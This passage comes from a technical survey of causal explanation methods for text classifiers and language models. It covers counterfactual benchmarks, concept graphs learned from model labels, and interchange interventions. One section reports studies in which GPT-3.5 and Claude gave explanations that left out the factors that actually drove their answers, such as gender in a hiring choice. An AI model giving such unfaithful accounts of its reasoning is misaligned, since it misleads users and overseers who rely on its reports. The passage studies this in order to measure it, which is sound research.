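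Gat and colleagues also proposed order-faithfulness as a minimum requirement for a faithful explanation. An explanation meets it if it ranks one concept change above another exactly when the first has the larger true effect. They proved that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals always meet this requirement on average, whereas a hidden confounder can make any method based only on observed data fail. But the proof for counterfactuals assumes that they produce the right prediction on average, which isn't guaranteed when a language model writes them.

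### Counterfactuals from a known causal model

The *LIBERTy* benchmark (January 2026) tests this by generating texts from three fully known causal models written by Toker and colleagues. Two are the earlier models of patients, with seven symptoms, and of job applicants, whose quality depends on education, work experience, volunteering and certificates. The third, which includes concepts such as department and seniority, generates interviews with nurses, and the classifier predicts whether they have experienced violence at work.

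To write each text of a little over 300 words, GPT-4o receives a persona and a template as well as the concept values. The persona for one patient is a psychiatric technician who watches birds, and the template is an outline abstracted from a real post. These two inputs play the role of noise for the text, since they make posts with identical symptoms differ. To create a counterfactual, Toker and colleagues follow Pearl's three steps:

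1. Abduction: recover the noise behind the original text. They generated the text themselves, so they simply look up the noise terms, persona and template.
2. Action: set the chosen concept to its new value.
3. Prediction: recompute every concept that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write a new text from the updated values with the same persona and template.

GPT-4o always picks its most probable next token, because random choices would add differences we could not hold fixed. The procedure gives total effects, so if we remove a migraine patient's light sensitivity, the new post may also describe a milder headache, as in the earlier calculation.

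The classifiers to be explained were three small models trained on the generated texts (DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen-2.5) and two larger models that received only instructions (Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o). Eight explanation methods estimated the concept effects without access to the true counterfactuals. One used Gemini 1.5 Pro to edit the text. Five used matching, each with a different measure of similarity. Another, linear erasure, removed from the activations all information about a concept that a linear classifier could detect. The last, ConceptSHAP, divides credit among directions in the activations that represent concepts, and only ranks concepts over a whole dataset.

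Two scores compare a method's estimate M with the reference effect. The error distance is

ED = dist(ICaCE_f(x, a), M(x, a)),

where a is a concept change and dist averages three measures of how far two lists of numbers differ in direction and size. Zero is perfect. The order-faithfulness score compares two concept changes, a and b, made to the same text. It is the share of possible answers for which

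sign[ICaCE_f(x, a) − ICaCE_f(x, b)] = sign[M(x, a) − M(x, b)].

A perfect score is 1. Suppose removing light sensitivity lowers the probability of migraine by 50 percentage points and removing dizziness lowers it by 10. A method that estimates drops of 20 and 5 still scores the point for migraine, because it ranks the two effects correctly even though it gets their sizes wrong.

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
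|---|---|---|
| Matching, model fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching, predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching, predicted concept labels | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, general sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, pretrained model | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Linear erasure | 0.65 | 0.46 |

If no two effects were exactly equal, guessing every sign at random would give an order-faithfulness of about 0.5, so the bottom two methods did no better than chance. Linear erasure looks worse than it should because Toker and colleagues ran it only on the disease data and the three small classifiers. On the same data and classifiers, generated counterfactuals average 0.59 and 0.47, nearly as bad as linear erasure.

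The winning method also has an advantage that may not carry over to other classifiers. It measures similarity with a DeBERTa model trained to predict the same label, and its error is only 0.16 when the classifier is also DeBERTa. For GPT-4o the error rises to 0.48, only slightly below the 0.52 for matching on concept probabilities. On CVs rated by GPT-4o, generated counterfactuals had a lower error than the winning method, 0.43 against 0.50. The winning method also listed age instead of race among the three concepts that mattered most to those ratings, so an employer relying on it would not have learned that race was one of them.

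### Why generated counterfactuals won and then lost

In *CEBaB*, the reference texts were human edits, and a language model asked to edit a short review makes much the same changes as a person would. Toker and colleagues conclude that the earlier success showed how well models imitate human editing rather than how well they estimate causal effects. In *LIBERTy*, the reference comes from the equations. An editor who changes a woman's CV into a man's cannot know that this man would have had a master's degree, because that depends on equations and noise terms the editor never sees. Matched texts at least come from the same equations, so their concepts occur together in realistic ways.

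Better prompting did not solve the problem. For the main comparison, Toker and colleagues told Gemini which concepts were confounders and which were mediators. They call this the best of four prompts, but in their results a prompt that listed all the concepts did slightly better, with an error of 0.54 against 0.57 on CVs. The difference is too small to affect the ranking.

This result is weaker evidence against editing when the aim is to learn how a classifier responds to the text itself. The benchmark scores methods on how well they reproduce total effects, including changes in education that follow from a change in gender. To estimate the direct effect, an editor should leave education unchanged, which is much easier than guessing what the equations would have produced. *LIBERTy* doesn't test how well generated edits estimate direct effects.

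### Low sensitivity to race, gender and age

Toker and colleagues also use the counterfactuals to measure how strongly each classifier reacts to a concept. They add up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all answers and average the sum over many texts. They found that Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o often react less to demographic concepts than the fine-tuned classifiers do, and suggest that the developers of Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o trained them to. The last row of each half of the table gives the effect on the true label according to the equations.

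| Data and classifier | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVs: DeBERTa | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| CVs: Llama-3.1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| CVs: GPT-4o | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| CVs: true effect | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| Violence: DeBERTa | 0.35 | 1.19 | 0.76 |
| Violence: Llama-3.1 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Violence: GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Violence: true effect | 0.48 | 1.27 | 1.15 |

The CV results fit this explanation, but the violence results fit it poorly. In the violence results, GPT-4o reacts more strongly to race than any of the other four classifiers does. Llama-3.1 scores between 0.21 and 0.23 for all seven concepts, including department and seniority, so it doesn't single out demographics and may hardly be using the concepts.

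These figures are hard to interpret because they measure total effects. In the nurse data, race influences which department a nurse works in, and department has a very strong effect on GPT-4o's predictions, with a score of 1.20. The measured effect of race may therefore come partly or wholly through department. Low scores are hard to interpret for the same reason. Changing gender in the CV equations changes the level of education in roughly four cases out of ten. GPT-4o's score for education is 0.68, so those cases alone could account for most or all of its 0.21 for gender. We therefore can't tell from these scores whether an applicant's gender has any direct effect on GPT-4o's predictions.

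### Comparing what a model cites with what moves its answer

Researchers can also use concept effects to test a model's explanations of its own answers. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and kept everything else the same, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender.

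To turn such cases into a score, they give each concept two numbers. Its causal effect measures how far the probabilities of the answers shift when the concept changes and the others stay fixed, which makes it a direct effect:

CE(x, C) = average over c′ of D_KL(P(Y | x with C = c′) ‖ P(Y | x)).

Y is the model's answer, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The other number is the share of the model's explanations that present the concept as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between these two numbers across the concepts in a question. It is high if the model's explanations mostly cite the concepts that affect its answer.

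Matton and colleagues used 30 questions designed to elicit social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. They used GPT-4o to edit the questions and collected 50 responses to each version.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The estimates are very uncertain because there are so few questions. The 90% interval for GPT-3.5 on the social bias questions runs from 0.42 to 1.00, so the order of the models could easily be due to chance. The individual cases are more informative. One medical question describes a young woman with anorexia who collapsed and is now "alert and oriented". Removing that phrase changed Claude's preferred treatment from cognitive behavioural therapy to inpatient psychiatric care. This concept had by far the largest effect, 0.32, but Claude never mentioned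 it in its explanations and always cited her blood pressure and pulse, whose effect was 0.07.

The same question shows how the method can go wrong. Claude's explanations always cited the eating disorder, yet removing the statement that the patient was anorexic had an effect of only 0.04. The diagnosis may still have influenced Claude's answer, because the model could infer it from the remaining text, which said that she refused meals and called herself fat. Deleting a concept from the text doesn't necessarily delete it from the model's internal states. To address this, Matton and colleagues suggest changing several related concepts together.

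### Edits that change more than the concept

Edits can also change more than the intended concept. Matton and colleagues checked 100 of their edited questions by hand and found errors in 6% of the social bias sample and 10% of the medical one. In one question, a Black man was fidgeting with his pockets and a White woman was asking about prices. The edit was supposed to swap their races, but it also swapped their genders, so a White woman was now fidgeting. If the model's answer changes, either race or gender could be the reason.

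The reference texts in *LIBERTy* also have side effects, because GPT-4o writes each counterfactual afresh. In one CV, the only concept that changes is the applicant's socioeconomic background, from low to medium, but the new version also says that she has increased client engagement and led teams. A classifier that ignores social background might well give her a higher rating. In another pair, Toker and colleagues remove a patient's weakness. The new post no longer says she is tired, but it adds that her symptoms make it hard to keep up with her young niece and nephew, which still hints at weakness. Human judges gave the counterfactuals 4.4 out of 5 for plausibility, but they were rating whether the same person could have written both texts in parallel worlds, and a text with an invented achievement would pass that test.

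Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, offer a partial remedy. They study reward models, which score a language model's responses and help to train it. When a language model rewrites a response to change its sentiment, it also tends to correct typos and alter the tone or length. When they reversed the sentiment of many responses and then reversed it again, the scores did not return to their original values, which showed that these extra changes affect the scores.

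Their solution is to compare the first rewrite with the second and ignore the original. Suppose a response with a positive tone and some typos scores 5, where the positive tone adds 2 points and correcting the typos would add 0.5. Rewriting it in a negative tone also corrects the typos, so the score becomes 5 − 2 + 0.5 = 3.5, and comparing this with the original puts the effect of tone at only 1.5. Rewriting it back gives a positive response without typos, which scores 5.5. The difference between the two rewrites is 2, the correct effect of tone.

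The same trick would help with the earlier headache sentence, which gained the words "since this morning" when it lost the light sensitivity. If we put the light sensitivity back and keep the new phrase, both posts mention the morning, so any difference in the diagnosis is due to the light sensitivity.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives correct averages under two assumptions. The side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add to the score independently of the concept. Rewrites that change symptoms can easily violate both. Removing a symptom tends to shorten a post and restoring it tends to lengthen the post, so the change in length doesn't cancel. And if the rewrite accidentally adds a fever, light sensitivity will no longer affect the headache classifier's score, so the two effects don't add. Even when the assumptions hold, the proof guarantees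 only the average effect, not the effect for any particular patient.

### Effects from end to end

A clean edit that changes the answer is strong evidence that the classifier uses the text's information about a concept. Edits can also test the equation behind a graph if they cover combinations of concepts. For the headache graph, this means trying all eight combinations of light sensitivity, fever and facial pressure.

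Editing the text can't show how the model gets from the text to its answer. The graphs underlying *CEBaB* and *LIBERTy* describe how texts come to be written and treat the whole classifier as a single step at the end, so the measured effects don't show what happens inside it. For example, networks A and B, described earlier, have identical concept effects but work differently inside.

The same problem arises with arrows between concepts. Suppose two classifiers rate CVs by degree and gender, with d = 1 for a master's and 0 for a bachelor's, and g = 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. Classifier P stores d and g separately and computes

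rating = d + 0.5g.

Classifier Q first computes the perceived quality of the degree, q = d + 0.5g, and then uses q as the rating. P and Q give every CV the same rating. In both, a master's adds 1 point and being a man adds half a point, whichever CV we edit and whatever we hold fixed. But their faithful graphs differ, because the arrow from gender goes directly to the rating in P and to the perceived quality of the degree in Q.

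To distinguish P from Q, we need evidence about their internal concepts. One source is the labels that a model assigns to concepts along chains of counterfactual texts. Another is an interchange intervention. For example, we can take the state that represents the degree for a man with a master's and copy it to a woman with a master's. After this change, P still rates her 1, but Q rates her 1.5.

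## Evidence from graphs learned from a model's own concept labels

We can also try to learn a concept graph from data instead of proposing one and testing it. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues ask a language model which concepts it finds in many texts, then use an algorithm to infer the graph's arrows from the answers. Like editing texts, this method requires only queries to the model. Running it on Google's Gemini 2 Flash cost about $540. They also applied it to two smaller open models, Qwen3-14B and gpt-OSS-20B.

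In principle, such a graph could distinguish the CV classifiers P and Q, even though edited texts could not. When asked how good a master's degree is, Q should rate a man's degree above a woman's, while P should rate them equally. But this works only if the same internal state produces both the model's answer and its rating of the CV. Many of the doubts about the method concern whether this condition holds.

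### Turning texts into concept labels

The model first classifies every text, and its predictions replace the correct answers in the dataset because the graph is meant to explain those predictions, including the mistakes.

The model then receives small batches of texts, with equal numbers from each predicted class, and generates concepts that help to tell the classes apart. Every ten batches, a filter keeps only the concepts that point to some classes but not all of them in a large enough share of the texts. That share must exceed one divided by the number of classes, so a symptom must help to separate the three diseases in more than a third of the posts. The filter therefore removes rare symptoms and symptoms that fit every disease equally well. At most five concepts remain at the end.

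Here, a concept's label is the set of classes it supports in a particular text, whereas light sensitivity was earlier labeled only as present or absent. Fever gets the empty set if a post doesn't mention it, {influenza} if the fever fits only influenza, {sinusitis, influenza} if it fits both, and the full set if it fits all three diseases equally. With three classes, each concept has 2³ = 8 possible labels.

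### Filling in missing combinations

Five concepts with eight labels each can occur in 8⁵ = 32,768 combinations. The dataset has only 1,448 posts, taken from the synthetic patients of Toker and colleagues, so it can cover at most 4.4% of them. Many combinations would never occur in a sensible post, but the gaps still matter because testing whether fever makes a difference requires posts that differ on fever and match on the other four labels, which have 4,096 possible combinations.

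Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues fill the gaps by having the model rewrite each post again and again. One edit works like this:

1. Take a concept and pick a class at random, such as light sensitivity and migraine.
2. If the concept's label includes that class, ask the model to rewrite the post so that it no longer does. Otherwise, ask for a rewrite that adds the class.
3. Have the model label the new post. Accept it if the label changed as requested and no more than one or two other concepts changed their labels.
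4. If the post fails, tell the model which condition it broke and let it try again, up to five times. After that, skip the concept.

An accepted post becomes the starting point for the next edit. Each chain goes through all the concepts 11 times, so with five concepts, one original post can produce up to 55 new ones.

The procedure borrows from Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that explore a large space by random steps so that the places visited follow a chosen probability distribution. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues call their method only "MCMC-inspired" because it has no chosen distribution. The chain picks a class for each concept without regard to the others, which affects what the arrows between concepts can mean. If every edit changed only what it was supposed to, most of the correlations among concepts would fade. The correlations that remain come largely from edits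 the model couldn't carry out and from side effects.

Some side effects are what we want to find. Adding a fever may lead the model to read the patient's tiredness as a sign of influenza, which would justify an arrow from fever to fatigue. But the model may also have written more about tiredness while adding the fever, in which case the correlation comes from how it writes rather than how it interprets symptoms. The prompt asks the model to leave other symptoms alone, but its worked example, which is supposed to add a headache, adds one that gets worse with light and so introduces light sensitivity as well.

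The limit on side effects also makes the method reject some useful edits. With a limit of zero, it would reject every edit that revealed an influence between concepts. With a limit of one, it still rejects a clean change to fever if fever affects the model's labels for both fatigue and congestion.

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues decide when the chains have run long enough by measuring how much each new batch of posts shifts the overall distribution of label combinations. The shift shrinks anyway as the dataset grows, so they compare it with two extremes, one in which every new post has a new combination and one in which every new post repeats an old one. The measured shift starts near the first extreme and ends near the second, so more chains would probably add little.

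### Why the data leave several graphs possible

Inferring arrows from data is called causal discovery, and data from observation alone usually cannot settle the matter. Suppose we simplify the labels to "present" and "absent" and get these counts for 100 posts:

| | Congestion present | Congestion absent |
|---|---|---|
| Facial pressure present | 40 | 10 |
| Facial pressure absent | 10 | 40 |

One explanation is that facial pressure affects the model's reading of congestion, raising the chance of "present" from 20% to 80%. The reverse arrow explains the table equally well. In a third explanation, there is no arrow between the two, and both labels depend on whether the post is about a blocked nose. If half of the posts are, and each label independently matches the kind of post 89% of the time, the two labels agree in 0.89² + 0.11² ≈ 80% of posts, as in the table. Only under the first explanation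 would changing the model's state for facial pressure change its state for congestion.

A third variable sometimes helps determine the direction of an arrow. If two unrelated concepts both influence the answer, they become correlated among posts that received the same answer. A chain A → B → C doesn't produce this pattern. But the reversed chain A ← B ← C and the fork A ← B → C have the same independences as the original chain, because in all three, knowing A doesn't help predict C once we know B. An algorithm that uses only independences can't distinguish between them.

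It also has to assume that two variables are independent only when the graph's structure makes them so. Researchers call this assumption faithfulness, but it is unrelated to whether an explanation is faithful. The hiring classifier that favours men for engineering and women for nursing could violate it. If the data cover both jobs equally but don't record which job each person applied for, gender and rating look unrelated despite the arrow between them.

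Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues use an algorithm called σ-CG, from Forré and Mooij (2018), in *Constraint-based Causal Discovery for Non-Linear Structural Causal Models*. It tests many pairs of variables for independence, with different sets of other variables held fixed, and looks for the graph that conflicts least with the results:

loss(G) = sum of |log p − log α| over all test results that graph G contradicts.

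Here p is a test's p-value and α is the significance threshold, such as 0.01, so results with p close to α count for little. Several graphs may tie for the lowest loss, but one can still judge a single arrow by comparing the lowest loss among graphs that include it with the lowest loss among graphs that don't.

Most discovery algorithms rule out cycles, but σ-CG allows them, along with hidden common causes. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues wanted to allow cycles because they saw no reason to exclude them in advance. A network passes information forward from layer to layer, so no activation can affect itself. But an early layer's representation of fever could influence a middle layer's representation of fatigue, which could influence a later layer's representation of fever. In a graph with one node per concept, these influences form a cycle.

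The algorithm's guarantees don't fully carry over to this use. Forré and Mooij assume no selection bias, meaning that whether a case gets into the data doesn't depend on the values of the variables, but the acceptance rule keeps or discards posts because of their labels. A cycle among concept labels could also create independences that the algorithm doesn't expect, because the labels are discrete. According to *Constraint-Based Causal Discovery using Partial Ancestral Graphs in the presence of Cycles* (2020), the rule that σ-CG uses to read independences off a graph suits non-discrete variables, whereas discrete variables obey a stricter rule.

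### Results for three models and three tasks

Nobody knows the true graph of any of these models, so Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues test the learned graphs indirectly. They check how well logistic regression, a simple statistical model, predicts a node from the labels of its parents, which are the concepts with arrows into it. They compare this with predictions from every set of concepts that lacks at least one parent. The table gives the accuracy for the answer node and how often the parents were among the three best sets in repeated tests.

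| Task and model | Parents | Average alternative | Parents in top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: Gemini 2 Flash | 0.67 | 0.61 | 100% |
| Diagnosis: gpt-OSS-20B | 0.67 | 0.59 | 100% |
| Diagnosis: Qwen3-14B | 0.63 | 0.56 | 50% |
| Film reviews: Gemini 2 Flash | 0.80 | 0.77 | 80% |
| Film reviews: gpt-OSS-20B | 0.84 | 0.78 | 100% |
| Film reviews: Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 80% |
| Judging answers: Gemini 2 Flash | 0.79 | 0.74 | 58% |
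| Judging answers: gpt-OSS-20B | 0.83 | 0.78 | 53% |
| Judging answers: Qwen3-14B | 0.64 | 0.62 | 64% |

Guessing would be right a third of the time in diagnosis and half the time in the other tasks. A randomly chosen set would rank in the top three about 12% of the time. The parents beat the average alternative in all nine rows.

The paper's appendix contains the stronger claim that alternative sets sometimes tie with the parents but never outperform them. This is hard to reconcile with the result for Qwen3-14B in diagnosis, where the parents did not rank in the top three in half of the tests. According to the main text, the graphs also stop changing altogether once the chains have converged, but in the appendix this holds only for Gemini and Qwen. For gpt-OSS, a few arrows kept changing. Even a stable graph can be wrong, because more data of the same kind will reproduce the same error.

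For diagnosis, the three models produced nearly the same concepts but different arrows. For film reviews, the concepts differed too. All three sets included enjoyment, but Gemini's also included fulfilment, execution, sincerity and focus, while Qwen's also included audience appeal, expectation management, emotional impact and performance quality. Two of gpt-OSS's concepts, overall quality and recommendation, nearly restate the verdict they are supposed to explain.

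Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues ran the concept search only once for each model, and they acknowledge that grouping the texts differently might have produced other concepts. They conclude that the models reason differently about reviews. This may be true, but without a second run of each model, we can't tell whether the results differ more between models than between runs of the same model.

In the remaining task, the model reads a question from Reddit with two answers and picks the better one. What makes a good answer about food has little to do with what makes a good answer about programming, so Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues built a separate graph for each question, 76 in all. Each graph started from a single question and its two answers, so the model under study wrote nearly all the data.

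### What good prediction by parents can show

The test assumes that if the graph is right, the parents should contain all the information the other concepts carry about the answer. The obvious check is to add another concept to the parents and see whether the prediction improves, but the main comparison can't do this because it leaves out every set that contains all the parents.

It also makes the comparison a rather weak test. If all five concepts are parents of the answer, every alternative is a subset of the parents, so the full set should do better whatever the true causes are. If three of the five are parents, the alternatives contain fewer than 2.5 concepts on average. The top-three figures are more convincing than the averages because they also compare the parents with the best alternatives. Comparing the parents with other sets of the same size would be better still.

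For nodes other than the answer, the test doesn't follow from the theory. Effects can predict their causes, so a correct graph may well contain a concept that its children predict better than its parents do. This problem doesn't affect the answer node because it has no children.

Even a perfect score would be evidence only of association. In the table of 100 posts, facial pressure predicts congestion with 80% accuracy under all three explanations, including the one without an arrow.

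In diagnosis, the graph implies that the text can affect the model's answer only through four or five parent concepts, yet the labels of these concepts fail to predict about a third of the model's diagnoses. This may have a harmless explanation, since many of the rewritten posts have conflicting symptoms, the labels may be noisy, and logistic regression adds up the contributions of the concepts and may miss interactions between them. But the text may also influence the answer by other routes. One could investigate this by collecting posts with identical labels and measuring how often the model gives them different diagnoses. If this happens often, the labels leave out something that no method of combining them could recover.

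In a further experiment, adding the rewritten posts to the training data improved predictions overall. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues take this as a sign that the chains are necessary. However, they had expanded the test set by the same procedure, which favored training data that included rewritten posts.

### Whether the labels describe what produced the prediction

The model labels its concepts in response to a separate prompt, after making its diagnosis in another run. This is less of a problem for arrows from concepts to the answer. If a classifier looked only at the patient's sex, its answer would not change as the chains added and removed light sensitivity, and the correlation between light sensitivity and the answer would weaken. The chains therefore share some of the strength of the experiments with edited texts.

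A model's label for a concept may not match how it treats that concept when making a prediction, which is a serious problem for arrows between concepts. Classifier Q, for example, rates a man's degree above a woman's before computing the overall rating. If we ask Q to label the degree by itself, it might use only the title and give both candidates the same label, so the graph would miss the biased step. Conversely, classifier P could show a bias when we ask it to label the degree, even though that bias plays no part when it rates the CV.

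Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge that a model's assessments of its own texts are not always faithful, and suggest having human auditors or other models check them. Such checks would catch wrong labels, but a label can describe the text accurately without corresponding to anything the model used in its prediction. To test whether the model used the labeled concept, we would have to change the model's internal state during the prediction, as interchange interventions do.

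The labels also contain part of the answer. The labelling prompt lists the three diseases and has the model mark which of them each symptom fits "given the context of the description". A model could easily pick migraine first and then label the headache, the light sensitivity and the fatigue as fitting it. The diagnosis would then be a cause of the labels, which the graph can't show because Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues require the answer to have no outgoing arrows.

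The labelling prompt leaves out the model's earlier diagnosis and instructs the model to judge each symptom by how the patient describes it. The rewriting prompt forbids any mention or hint of a disease. These rules prevent the most obvious leaks, but they can't stop a model from making its own diagnosis while it reads. A stronger precaution would be to ask only whether each symptom is absent, mild or strong. Toker and colleagues generated the original posts from known symptom levels, so the labels for those posts could also be checked against those levels.

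Another difficulty is that the text is a common cause of all the labels. If the model labels each symptom separately and without randomness, the text determines every label. A graph with an arrow from the text to each concept, and no arrows between concepts, then fits the labels perfectly, whatever their correlations. The algorithm can't rule out this graph by holding the text fixed, because no two posts have the same text. The model actually labels all the symptoms in one response, so its label for fever may influence its later label for fatigue, even if nothing similar happens during diagnosis.

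The arrows differ from model to model, although all three models started from the same posts. This is the best evidence that the arrows reflect something about the models, because graphs that described only the posts should match. But each model also wrote its own counterfactuals, so the differences may come from how the models write. Having all three models label the same set of rewritten posts would separate differences in labeling from differences in writing.

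Finally, the method assumes, without testing it, that the text affects the model's answer only through the concepts. The judging task provides evidence against this, since swapping the order of the two answers being judged changed the model's choice in more than 30% of cases. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues included both orders equally often, which keeps the order from distorting the other results. But the graphs have no node for the order, even though it is apparently one of the main influences on the model's choices.

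### Using the same ingredients to study the world

*Discovering and Reasoning of Causality in the Hidden World* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents COAT, the method most similar to this one. COAT has a different goal, which is to use language models to find the causes of things outside the model, such as customers' product ratings. One language model reads some reviews and proposes factors, another labels every review for each factor, and a causal discovery algorithm identifies which factors matter for the ratings. COAT then shows the first model the reviews whose ratings the current factors explain worst, and asks it for more factors.

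In one test, GPT-4 wrote 200 apple reviews based on known values of size, aroma, taste and other factors. Five of the factors belonged to the rating's Markov blanket, which is the set of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other causes of those effects. Once we know these, no other factor helps predict the rating. When GPT-4o saw the reviews once, it found three of the five. With COAT's feedback, every factor it proposed was one of the five.

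COAT couldn't determine the direction of the arrow between taste and juiciness. It marks the undecided end of such an arrow with a small circle. The same notation would improve the graphs of Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues by showing which arrows the data support and which depend on assumptions.

Liu and colleagues use the language model only as a measuring instrument, and they warn that its labelling mistakes act as measurement error and can mislead the discovery algorithm. The algorithm can also be misled when a label differs from the state that a classifier actually uses. Suppose a classifier answers sinusitis exactly when its internal state registers facial pressure, which happens in half of the posts, and congestion has no effect on its answer. The two symptoms agree in 80% of posts, and the label for facial pressure matches the internal state 90% of the time, regardless of congestion.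 Among posts labelled as having no facial pressure, the classifier will still answer sinusitis for 31% of those with congestion and only 3% of those without. The algorithm will therefore draw a false arrow from congestion to the answer.

COAT also helps show how little a graph of a model differs from a graph of the world. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues use the model's prediction instead of the true diagnosis, so the final node is clearly about the model. The other nodes still depend mostly on what the posts say, and symptoms occur together in the original posts because of the equations of Toker and colleagues.

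### Models that compute their answers through a graph

Researchers can avoid having to discover a concept graph by building a model that has to use one. The simplest such model is a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a set of named concepts from the input and then computes its answer from those concepts. It treats the concepts as independent of one another given the input, and as direct causes of the answer.

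In *Causal Concept Graph Models*, Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) drop both restrictions. During training, their network learns which concepts to compute from which others, while a penalty discourages cycles and a threshold removes weak connections. The network then makes its predictions by following the graph it has learned. On photographs of celebrities, for example, it predicted lipstick directly from attractiveness, and indirectly from smiling and high cheekbones. The graph describes how the model predicts lipstick, though it is not a sound explanation of why people wear it. A user who objects to these connections can intervene on the graph.

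On four datasets, three of them image datasets, the models were only 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary network. Dominici and colleagues also tested whether they could block one concept's influence on another by fixing every concept in between. The remaining effect was exactly zero in their models, while at least 97% of the effect remained in ordinary concept bottleneck models. The zero follows from the design, so it confirms that the network works as intended. No graph learned from labels comes with a comparable guarantee. As Dominici and colleagues point out, a second model that imitates the first one's predictions need not have a similar structure.

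A built-in graph does not have to match causes in the real world. Dominici and colleagues give the example of a model that infers smoking from lung cancer and then heart attacks from smoking. It may predict heart attacks well, even though smoking causes lung cancer and not the reverse. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead combines causal discovery with background knowledge to make the graph match real dependencies. A doctor would probably prefer that kind of model, but both kinds show which concepts the model computes from which others.

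In both designs, each concept also receives information from the input that has no human-readable meaning. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that when some of the concepts were removed, the model stayed accurate because the missing information was carried by this other input. A built-in graph can therefore be right about every arrow between concepts and still omit much of what determines the answer. Such a model also has to be trained for the purpose, so it can't help a hospital understand a language model it already has.

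## Evidence from swapping internal states

If the hospital has its classifier's weights, it can test a concept graph on the classifier as it is, by running interchange interventions on real posts. The difficulty is knowing what to swap. The formal definitions start from a given alignment map, but nobody tells the hospital which layer, which word position and which part of the activations stand for light sensitivity. Researchers have to search for the map, usually like this:

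1. Choose a task that the model does well and a graph with its equation, such as migraine = light sensitivity AND NOT fever.
2. Choose a layer and a word position, such as layer 10 at the last word of the post.
3. Pair up posts. For each pair, use the graph to compute the answer the classifier should give if the base post took its light sensitivity from the source post.
4. Look for a part of the activations at that place whose swaps produce these answers as often as possible.
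5. Measure the accuracy on new pairs, then try other places and other graphs.

### The first searches

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* carried out step 4 by trying one block of activations after another. The task was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The sentences came from templates. A known algorithm solves the task by working out how the words relate, then the phrases, then the whole sentences. A BERT model trained on the task got 88.5% of a hard test set right, while a BiLSTM, an older kind of network, got 46.3%.

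The algorithm has 14 intermediate steps. For each one, the researchers tested a small graph in which only that step comes between the sentences and the answer. They took 1,000 examples that the network got right, swapped internal states between all million ordered pairs, and looked for the largest group of examples within which every swap gave the predicted answer. To rule out states with no effect, they required that at least one swap in the group should change the answer. For almost every step, they found a sizeable group in BERT and a much smaller one in the BiLSTM.

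They also trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a concept from the activations. The probes could identify the relation between the two object phrases in nearly every place tested, but swaps succeeded in only a few. So in most places the activations encoded the relation, but the model's answer did not depend on it there.

BERT's training data included labelled pairs of phrases for every intermediate step, so its result is less surprising than it looks. Without those pairs, its accuracy fell to 54.5%. The study shows that BERT used steps it had been trained on, but doesn't show that networks tend to learn such steps without that training.

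The search was also slow, requiring 154 experiments of more than an hour each on a small model. It could only swap whole activation vectors, so it couldn't separate two concepts stored at the same position.

### Learning a rotation

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, solved both problems with distributed alignment search. Instead of trying blocks in turn, it learns a rotation R of the activations, after which the first k coordinates are supposed to stand for the concept. If h_b and h_s are the activations for the base and source texts, the swap replaces h_b with

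h* = R⁻¹(first k coordinates of R h_s, remaining coordinates of R h_b).

The search then adjusts R in small steps to reduce the total

L(R) = sum over pairs (b, s) of CE(network's answer to b with h*, graph's answer to b with the concept from s).

CE is the cross-entropy, which here is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the graph's answer. If the graph predicts migraine after a swap and the network assigns migraine 80%, the pair adds 0.22 to the total. If the network assigns it 10%, the pair adds 2.30. The network's own weights stay fixed.

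In one experiment, a small network was trained on the earlier task of deciding whether two pairs of objects are alike. The proposed graph first checks each pair for equality and then compares the results. Distributed alignment search found an alignment with an accuracy of 1.00, while the best search over blocks of units reached 0.60. A rival graph that stores the identity of the first object never scored above 0.55, and chance is 0.50. These scores come from the pairs used to train the rotation, so they may be somewhat inflated.

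A second experiment shows that a perfect score can be misleading. BERT judged sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The graph had two concepts: whether the first word entails the second, and whether the sentences contain a negation, which reverses the answer. This graph also reached 1.00. But a second rotation, learned inside the subspace for entailment, split it almost perfectly into one part for each word. BERT had stored the two words side by side, and later layers worked out how they were related. The same attempt to split the subspace failed on the equality network, which had stored "equal" or "unequal" without the objects.

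A subspace labelled "light sensitivity" could likewise store the patient's phrase about light rather than a judgement about light sensitivity that the model computes later. The swaps would give the right answers whether the subspace held the phrase or the judgement.

### Price tagging in Alpaca

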